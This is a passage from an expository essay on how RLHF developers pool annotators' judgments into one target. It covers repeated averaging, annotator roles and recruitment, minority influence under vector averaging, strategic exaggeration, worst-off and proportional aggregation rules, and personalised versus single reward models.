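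Lehrer himself later accepted that refusing can be rational. *Consensus, Negotiation and Mediation* (Lehrer, 1997) considers negotiators who give everyone else a weight of zero to avoid being co-opted. To keep the group together, Lehrer proposes a mediator, or "default referee", who receives a standard weight from every member and gives some weight to each of them. The group then reaches consensus again, but the referee's weights affect the result, as the mediator's did in the earlier example.

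### Whether to average more than once

Suppose Ben accepts the first two steps and moves to 0.54. He has then given Anna's opinion 40% of the weight, which is all he thought it deserved. By the time the group reaches 0.70, her starting position accounts for two-thirds of his view, though he has learned nothing new about blunt replies, only that Anna changes her mind slowly. Martini and colleagues object that repeated averaging counts the same evidence twice and rewards stubbornness. They also ask why people would keep their weights fixed while watching how others revise.

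Another person's revision can be informative. In Bradley's example, Ann knows that Bob knows whether Cara is reliable. If Bob adopts Cara's view, Ann learns something about Cara and has a reason to revise again, this time giving Cara more weight than before. Averaging again with the old weights would not reflect what she learned.

Lehrer and Wagner also replied that the weights can differ between rounds, so that each round adds a different kind of information. The first round's weights reflect how well people judge the subject, the second round's how well they judge one another's expertise, the third round's how well they judge one another's ability to recognise expertise, and so on. Carol might think little of Ben's views on complaints but defer to him because Anna does, and Carol trusts Anna to recognise expertise.

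This avoids the double counting, but Martini and colleagues doubt that anyone could form the opinions it requires beyond the first few rounds. People also get worse at these assessments as the assessments become more remote, so later rounds should count for less, and nothing in the model ensures that they do. Even the first weights may be a poor guide, since Martini and colleagues cite research on expert judgment which found that people who seem more expert usually aren't more accurate.

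### A question of fact and a choice of restaurant

Martini and colleagues conclude that the argument faces serious problems for factual disputes but holds considerable promise for preferences and values.

The objection succeeds in the following factual case. Suppose a chatbot makes equal numbers of claims about history, medicine and law. Anna checks 20 historical claims and finds 18 correct. Ben checks 20 medical claims, Carol checks 20 legal ones, and each finds 6 correct. Their starting estimates of the chatbot's overall accuracy are therefore 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Together they have found 30 of 60 claims correct, so the best estimate is 0.5. Repeated averaging takes them to 0.70 because Anna gives the others little weight, and that weighting has nothing to do with the chatbot. Equal influence would have given the right answer, but to know that, they would need to know who had checked what,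 and then they could just add up the results.

Martini and colleagues suggest that, for preferences, a weight can express how much one person cares about satisfying another. Lehrer and Wagner had always intended their model for more than facts. *Consensus and Philosophical Issues* (Lehrer and Wagner, 1981) begins with politics and ethics, and *Consensus through respect* (Wagner, 1978) gives the example of a group allocating funds.

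Suppose Anna and Ben are going out to dinner, and Anna wants Thai food while Ben wants Dutch. Ben gives Anna's preference half of his weight, but she gives his only a tenth of hers. After repeated averaging, Anna has five-sixths of the influence on the result. Ben could object that he offered her only half of his weight and ended up with what Martini and colleagues call a "covert dictatorship".

Their answer is that Ben has learned how much the choice matters to her. Perhaps she is a vegetarian, or rarely gets the chance to eat Thai food. Ben also still wants to agree with her after the first round, so he has a reason to keep moving toward her view. Because that reason is a wish rather than evidence, acting on it twice isn't double counting. This seems to rescue the third step of the argument.

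But Anna may hold firm because she doesn't care what Ben wants. Martini and colleagues say this makes no difference. A vegan who insists on a particular restaurant could be described as having a very strong preference or as refusing to make a small compromise, and they think observation can't distinguish the two. This is the least convincing part of their defence. It gives Anna an incentive to pretend she can't compromise, just as averaging with limits gave her an incentive to overstate her limits. Friends who often eat together can notice this and take turns, but strangers have less protection.

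The defence also assumes that the members want a genuine consensus, that they care more about reaching it than about their remaining differences, and that their fundamental personal values don't conflict. A group choosing dinner meets these conditions, but a group debating abortion probably doesn't, so the argument covers fewer moral disagreements than it first appears to.

Many disputes mix the two kinds. Bradley describes Bob adopting Alice's ranking of some restaurants. He may want her to enjoy the evening, admire her taste, or know that she cares only about price and infer which places are cheap. The last reason is factual, so all the factual objections apply again. Similarly, when an annotator marks a reply as too blunt, the label doesn't show whether they are expressing a personal dislike, predicting how customers will react, or applying a professional standard.

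### Whether annotators meet the premises

When the average score for blunt replies settles, annotators gain no reason to adopt it. They assign no weights to one another, and most never see anyone else's labels. Each annotator's share of the labels reflects how much work they did rather than how much the others respect their judgment. Annotators also usually have no joint decision to make and no particular wish to agree.

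The averaged score is hard to defend as a stand-in for the consensus the annotators would have reached by talking. That consensus would depend on how much weight each annotator gave the others' views, which nobody has asked them, and the Americans in the DEBATE experiment barely moved towards one another when they talked. A developer also can't easily claim that the annotators consented to the method, since they seldom choose the pooling rule and may not know what it is.

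Agreement and disagreement among annotators can still matter, depending on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles, in which annotators extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence about either a fact or the community's own views, or hold authority as representatives of the public.

| Role | Should annotators agree? | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Yes | Someone has misread what the designers want, or the instructions are unclear |
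| Evidence about a fact | Yes, if they are competent | Someone is wrong, or the question is hard |
| Evidence about the community's views | Only as far as the community does | The community is divided |
| Authority as representatives | Not necessarily | There is a real conflict to settle fairly |

InstructGPT's annotators had the first role. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In this role, a consensus among annotators has no authority of its own. If Anna, Ben and Carol all settle on 0.70 and the designers want 0.4, the target should be 0.4.

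Agreement on a question of fact is most informative when annotators reach it separately. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them copy the third, all three always agree but are right only 70% of the time. Coyne describes an Anthropic project from 2022 that let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, partly in the hope of benefiting from the wisdom of the crowd. He thinks the project's Slack channel for discussing hard cases diluted the annotators' judgments with the designers' own.

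Coyne advises developers not to use agreement as a test of quality when the evidence concerns a community's views. This makes sense if annotators report their own reactions. But one of his sample instructions asks whether the community would find an output offensive. Annotators who answer that question are all estimating the same fact, so disagreement would mean some of them have misjudged the community.

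Annotators don't have authority just because they are annotators. Coyne argues that a group of them can acquire authority if it is randomly chosen or otherwise representative, and if the designers agree to be bound by it, much as a government can set up an independent agency and submit to its supervision. He compares such a group to a small legislature, whose members can disagree without anyone having made a mistake, so they need a fair way to decide. He offers majority rule as a starting point but thinks the choice needs further moral argument.

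The restaurant defence doesn't apply to representatives. Ben can give up his own choice of dinner for Anna's sake, but if he represents the public on a panel, he is giving up other people's say. A discussion that leaves Anna with two-thirds of the influence would defeat the purpose of choosing a representative panel, even if all three members sincerely accepted 0.70.

Many projects don't make annotators' role clear. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose standard to apply. Anna might rate by the company's standard, Ben by his own and Carol by the public's. Their ratings of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 would be answers to three different questions, and 0.70 would not be an answer to any of them. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. He also warns that a company could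 select annotators who share its views, present the results as independent judgments, and so appear to shed responsibility that it still has.

Coyne proposes collecting labels separately for different kinds of question. Designers could decide a model's tone, competent annotators could check the dose of a medicine, and representatives could decide whether the model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when those qualities conflict, and he notes that this decision raises the same choice between the three roles.

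## Whose views the target represents

Anna, Ben and Carol's consensus of 0.70 is stable, and all three may sincerely hold it. But no common standard of representation would give 0.70 for their initial ratings of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Standard | Target it gives |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.3 |
| Majority, choosing between always blunt and always gentle | Always gentle |
| Proportional shares, with each person choosing a third of the replies | Blunt a third of the time |
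| Smallest gap for whoever is furthest from the target | 0.6 |

The majority and proportional rows are based on the assumption that Anna would choose the blunt reply and the other two the gentle one. If each person instead followed their own rating on their turn, proportional shares would give a blunt reply half the time, the same as the mean.

The consensus of 0.70 would be the mean of a different group, with four people who share Anna's view and two who share Ben's and Carol's. But if a developer surveys the three only after they have talked, 0.70 looks perfectly representative. A standard therefore has to specify whose positions count and when to record them.

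How bad 0.70 is also depends on the standard. It is 0.2 from the mean of 0.5 and 0.4 from the median. At 0.70, Ben and Carol are each 0.4 from their starting ratings, while at the mean, Anna is 0.4 from hers. The largest gap is the same in both cases, so someone who cares only about that gap has no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.70.

### Where unequal weight enters

In ordinary RLHF, decisions about hiring, quality control and instructions determine how much each annotator counts, and nobody writes these weights down. Coyne notes that technical reports often justify those decisions only partly or not at all.

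Whose views the target represents depends first on who is recruited to label the data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build their training data, describes the people who labelled data for an early Anthropic project in 2022. They all lived in the United States, 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university education. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says outside platforms engage and manage the workers. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and that who those people are remains an open question. He also asks whether labelling all day changes people's preferences, which would make even a well-chosen workforce less like the public over time.

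Some public datasets draw on a wider pool of people and report more about them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a set of comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median participant completed 26 conversations, but the busiest completed 249. One person's labels hardly matter in a dataset that size, but differences in productivity matter more if the most prolific annotators tend to share an outlook. A tenth of the annotators would supply half the labels if each did nine times as much work as everybody else. The early Anthropic project selected the most prolific workers.

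Developers also remove annotators. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer response A and 30 prefer B. If the developer drops 20 of those who prefer B, the chance that two annotators picked at random agree rises from 58% to 78%, and A's share of the labels rises from 70% to 87.5%, though nobody's judgment has improved. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, argues that standard agreement statistics reward this kind of removal. Its claim that high agreement requires such removal goes too far, since clearer instructions can also raise agreement, but the statistics can't show which of the two caused an increase.

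Removal is sometimes necessary, because some annotators click at random or always give the same answer to finish sooner. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for finding such people. Many were about equally good at it, but some were far more likely than others to throw out honest annotators who disagreed with the rest. Under most methods, removing more people reduced the variety of opinion without catching spammers any more accurately. The methods look for erratic answers, but on subjective questions spammers were often less random than honest annotators. (Anthropic's early project didn't filter workers on agreement, so it avoided this problem.)

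The remaining disagreements have to be resolved. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which assessed how language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 reported their annotators, includes categories for majority votes, expert rulings, discussion until consensus, and keeping every label as a distribution. Each method weights people's views differently. An expert who rules on disputed items has all the weight on those items. Discussion can favour whoever is slowest to give way, as it did with Anna. Only the distribution keeps the original share of each label, and training may still increase the larger shares at the expense of the smaller ones.

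Finally, annotators may all have to follow the same instructions. If a company's guidelines say that replies to complaints should be gentle, their labels will favour gentle replies whatever they think, and even a perfectly representative pool will reproduce the company's view. According to the Community Alignment paper, annotators often have to apply an outside rubric, but its own participants were told to label by their own opinion.

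Public-input exercises try to give the public some influence over the instructions themselves. An early one, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), describes a process for bringing public input into a model's training, developed out of concern that existing models reflected only a limited part of society. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. OpenAI compared the answers with its Model Spec, which sets out how it intends its models to behave. It found that people largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they didn't.

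That gives the public some influence, but OpenAI had written the document and decided which changes to make. People may also accept a rule that they wouldn't have proposed. In another OpenAI project, a dataset called CoVal, about 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked responses and wrote their own criteria for good ones. OpenAI then cleaned and combined the criteria, so its choices affected that result too. The sample averaged about 53 people per country. If 53 people were a random sample of a country's population and split evenly on a question, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points.

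### What averaging does to a minority

Even when everybody takes part and reports honestly, averaging can give a minority less than its share. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* for a method of deciding whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Millions of people had answered such questions in the Moral Machine, an online experiment. Other researchers then proposed representing each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the outcome and averaging those weights across people. The car would choose whichever outcome scored higher on the averages.

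Feffer and colleagues consider a majority and a minority. Everyone within a group has the same preferences, represented as a vector of weights. All the vectors have the same length, so nobody gains influence by using larger numbers. Doubling all of a person's weights wouldn't change their choices, so how much the groups disagree depends on the angle between their vectors. If outcomes are equally likely to differ in any direction, groups whose vectors are 90° apart disagree about half of all choices, and groups 180° apart disagree about all of them.

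Let $\alpha$ be the minority's share of the population and $\varphi$ the angle between the groups. The averaged vector lies at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

The minority wins a fraction $\psi/\varphi$ of the disputed choices. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
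|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority's influence is close to its share when the groups nearly agree, and almost zero when they disagree about nearly everything. If the groups' vectors are exactly opposed, their average is shorter than the majority's vector but points the same way. Since only direction matters, the majority then wins every dispute. By contrast, the minority's 30% would still affect an average of the groups' ratings of a single outcome.

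The calculation also applies to a simple reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features. If comparisons are equally likely to point in any direction and both groups always choose the response they prefer, the model fitted to their pooled labels ranks responses exactly as the averaged vector does. The percentages are illustrations, because real comparisons are less evenly spread and people within a group differ.

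### When people exaggerate

People who know that a developer will average their answers have a reason to exaggerate. Ben and Carol want 0.3, and can get it by both reporting 0, since the mean of 0.9, 0 and 0 is 0.3. If Anna responds by reporting 1, the mean becomes 0.33, and none of them can do better by changing their report. The target settles at 0.33, while the mean of their honest answers is 0.5.

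In Feffer and colleagues' model, the majority does even better. A minority of 30% can turn the average at most 25° away from whatever the majority reports. In general, the sine of this maximum angle is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the minority's share. The majority can therefore report a vector turned 25° from its true preferences, away from the minority. When the minority turns the average back as far as it can, the average matches the majority's true preferences, and the minority wins no disputes.

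This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither group can gain by changing its report alone, only if the minority has nothing better to do. It could pull the average 25° in the other direction instead. That makes no sense if the groups' preferences are fairly close, because it takes the average further from what the minority wants. But if the groups are nearly opposite, the minority can get closer to its own preferences by going round the other way. The majority would then lean the other way too, and the reports would never settle. Feffer and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists exactly when

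$$\varphi < 180^\circ - \arcsin\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

The reports settle only if the majority is large enough and the groups' preferences are close enough. The groups must be less than 155° apart for a minority of 30%, and less than 125° apart for a minority of 45%, which can turn the average much further. Whenever the reports settle, the majority wins every dispute. With groups 90° apart, a minority of 30% wins 26% of disputes if everyone is honest, 28% if only the minority exaggerates, and none at the equilibrium.

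Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group needn't coordinate for this to happen, as long as they know the groups' sizes and which way the average points. Paid annotators usually don't know these things, and many probably don't care enough to act on them. A public consultation about a well-known model is a more likely target, because campaign groups can tell their supporters what to say.

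Other rules remove the incentive to exaggerate but have drawbacks. If the developer takes the median of each weight instead of the mean, each person's best strategy in this setting is to report honestly, but the majority wins every dispute even when everybody is honest. Picking one person at random and using their preferences also removes the incentive to exaggerate, and it gives a minority of 30% a 30% chance of getting its way. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance. If the draw happens once for all cars, one person's preferences determine whom every car spares.

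Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose charging annotators for their effect on other annotators. The developer chooses the target that minimises the total distance from everyone's reports. Each annotator then pays the amount by which including their report increases the total distance between the target and the others' reports.

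Suppose distance means the squared difference between two ratings, so that the target is the mean. Without Anna, the target would be 0.3, which would match Ben's and Carol's ratings exactly. With her, it is 0.5, which puts Ben and Carol each at a squared distance of 0.04, so Anna pays 0.08. If she exaggerates and reports 1, the target moves to 0.53. She gains 0.026 from the move but pays 0.029 more, so she loses overall. Park and colleagues prove that honest reporting is each rater's best strategy under this scheme, whatever the others report.

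The proof assumes that people value the charge and the target on the same scale. The scheme could also underrepresent people with unusual views, because they would pay the most for giving their views honestly and some would presumably stay away. Ben and Carol pay only 0.02 each, a quarter of what Anna pays, because their views are common. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most existing RLHF projects don't impose such charges, and suggest that a regulator could impose them through taxes or a company through adjusted payments.

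### Protecting whoever is worst off

A developer can choose the response that is best for the person it serves worst. Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from the mean to this extreme. If $r_i$ is the score that annotator $i$ would give a response, its combined score is

$$\frac{1}{a}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,a\,r_i}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of annotators and $a$ is a number the developer chooses. As $a$ approaches zero, the combined score approaches the mean. As $a$ becomes more and more negative, it approaches the lowest score that anyone gives.

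Suppose one response scores 10, 10 and 1 with three annotators, and another scores 6 with all of them. The mean favours the first response, by 7 to 6, and the worst-off rule favours the second, by 6 to 1. The choice switches when $a$ is about −0.1. The worst-off rule protects even the smallest groups, but it also lets one unhappy person block a response that suits everyone else.

A worst-off rule also strongly rewards exaggeration. It takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to one. In Park and colleagues' example, one annotator would split the probability between two answers 60/40 and all the others would split it 20/80, so the rule gives 33/67. If the lone annotator instead claims to want about 87/13, the result is the 60/40 split that person actually wanted, no matter how many other annotators there are.

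Such a rule also requires data on how strongly people feel, which ordinary comparisons don't record. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent group from one split between strong opposing preferences, but that two can, under mild conditions. Developers would have to track which labels came from the same person.

### Giving each view its share

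Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for a policy that gives each response roughly as often as people rank it first. Comparisons don't reveal first choices directly, but they do limit them. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so the share of people who rank it first can't exceed its lowest win rate. The method calculates this limit for each response and makes the probabilities proportional to it:

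$$u_i = \min_{j\neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the example of the three critiques of the weak short story, 55% of annotators rank the blunt one first and 45% the gentle one. The lowest win rate is 55% for the blunt critique, 45% for the gentle one, and 0% for the praise, which everybody ranks below the gentle critique. The model therefore gives the blunt critique 55% of the time and the gentle one 45%. The Borda count picks the gentle one, while Nash learning picks the blunt one.

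The limits are sometimes less informative. Suppose half the annotators rank the blunt critique first, the gentle critique second and praise last, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. Every pair splits evenly, so each response gets a third, including the gentle critique that nobody ranks first. The win rates would be the same in a group where half rank them gentle, blunt, praise and half rank them praise, blunt, gentle, so no method that uses only win rates can distinguish the two groups. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ possible responses, no such method can guarantee every view more than $2/M$ of its proportional share.

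Proportionality also means choosing responses that most people like less. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every view some fixed fraction of its share and always choose a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. They tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred its recommendations to a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. But every film got at least 49% of its proportional share under their method, while some got nothing under RLHF.

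The results for a language model were less encouraging. Kim and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on simulated people's favourite colours. Responses from the proportional version beat those of the original model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for a model trained with direct preference optimisation. But the worst-represented colour got only 9% of its share. A setting in the method lets developers adjust the balance between representation and popularity, but these results suggest they may give up a lot of popularity for a modest gain in representation.

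### Separate models for separate groups

Developers can also avoid pooling people who want different things. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) compared one pooled reward model with three separate ones. They used 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise responses, one detailed and one technical, and raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. An algorithm sorted their 971 comparisons into three clusters without being told which group each came from, and each cluster got its own reward model.

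| Group, as the paper labels it | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The figures show how often each model predicted a group's choices. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets majorities dominate, but each of the three groups had 20 raters, so none was a majority. The pooled model also did slightly worse than chance overall, which suggests it learned little that applied to new raters. The simulation shows that a pooled model can serve equally large groups unequally, and that separate models can serve all of them better when their tastes conflict. But the researchers programmed that conflict, so the simulation can't show how often real annotators differ so neatly.

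Real people would also have to supply enough labels. Park and colleagues show that using more clusters fits each person's tastes more closely but leaves less data for each model, making the models' scores less reliable. They reduce this problem by using everyone's data to learn which features of a response matter, then learning only the weights separately for each person or cluster. Even so, their test of personal reward models used the five most prolific annotators in a dataset of summaries, who supplied 5,373 comparisons each, while the median participant in Community Alignment supplied 67.

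Once the models exist, there has to be a way to choose which one a user gets. Halpern and colleagues list several options, including matching the user's stated preference, showing several responses side by side, and sampling from the models at random. They also warn that personalised models could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. These models are also vulnerable to the feedback loop between a user and an assistant.

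### The case for a single target

Some behaviour has to be the same for every user because it affects people who have no part in the conversation. If 2% of annotators wanted a model to help poison a neighbour's dog, a model that reflected views proportionally would help one time in fifty, and a personalised model might help users who wanted this every time. Representing more views is a good aim for tone, length and many contested questions, but it is a poor reason to vary a rule that protects third parties.

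A common target is also easier to criticise. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a public account of how models should behave gives more people something concrete to examine, question and improve. Outsiders would find a million personal reward models much harder to check, and a company could more easily deny responsibility for what those models do.

People may also endorse a compromise that none of them would have chosen. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three groups of equal size. Each proposal had a stated benefit for every group, such as fewer minutes of travel to an appointment. The study compared two rules. The utilitarian sum adds the groups' benefits, and the Nash product multiplies them, which penalises a proposal that leaves any group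 with very little. A proposal with benefits of 10, 10 and 1 has a higher sum than one with benefits of 6, 6 and 6 (21 against 18) but a lower product (100 against 216).

When the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the Nash product's proposal 54% of the time and the sum's 17% of the time. Participants who also saw charts chose the Nash product's proposal between 67% and 76% of the time. Participants also preferred it to the worst-off rule's proposal, a rule which would favour benefits of 6, 6 and 6 over 10, 10 and 5. The result without charts is less reliable, because those participants often seemed confused. When both rules recommended the same proposal, they chose it only 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

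The participants were judging other people's benefits, and might have been less generous if their own group had been the one giving something up. They also weren't offered a separate policy for each group, so the study helps a developer choose among single targets but doesn't show that people prefer a single target to separate policies. The choice of rule may also matter less often than the debate suggests. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product led to different recommendations in only 0.7% of cases in the Moral Machine data, although the figure was 15% in a larger dataset of everyday moral dilemmas.

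Even a developer who wants compromise has little reason to choose 0.70. Suppose each person's satisfaction is 1 minus the distance between the target and their starting rating. The Nash product, which is Anna's, Ben's and Carol's satisfactions multiplied together, is then highest at a target of about 0.37. It is lower at 0.70 than at the mean or the median.
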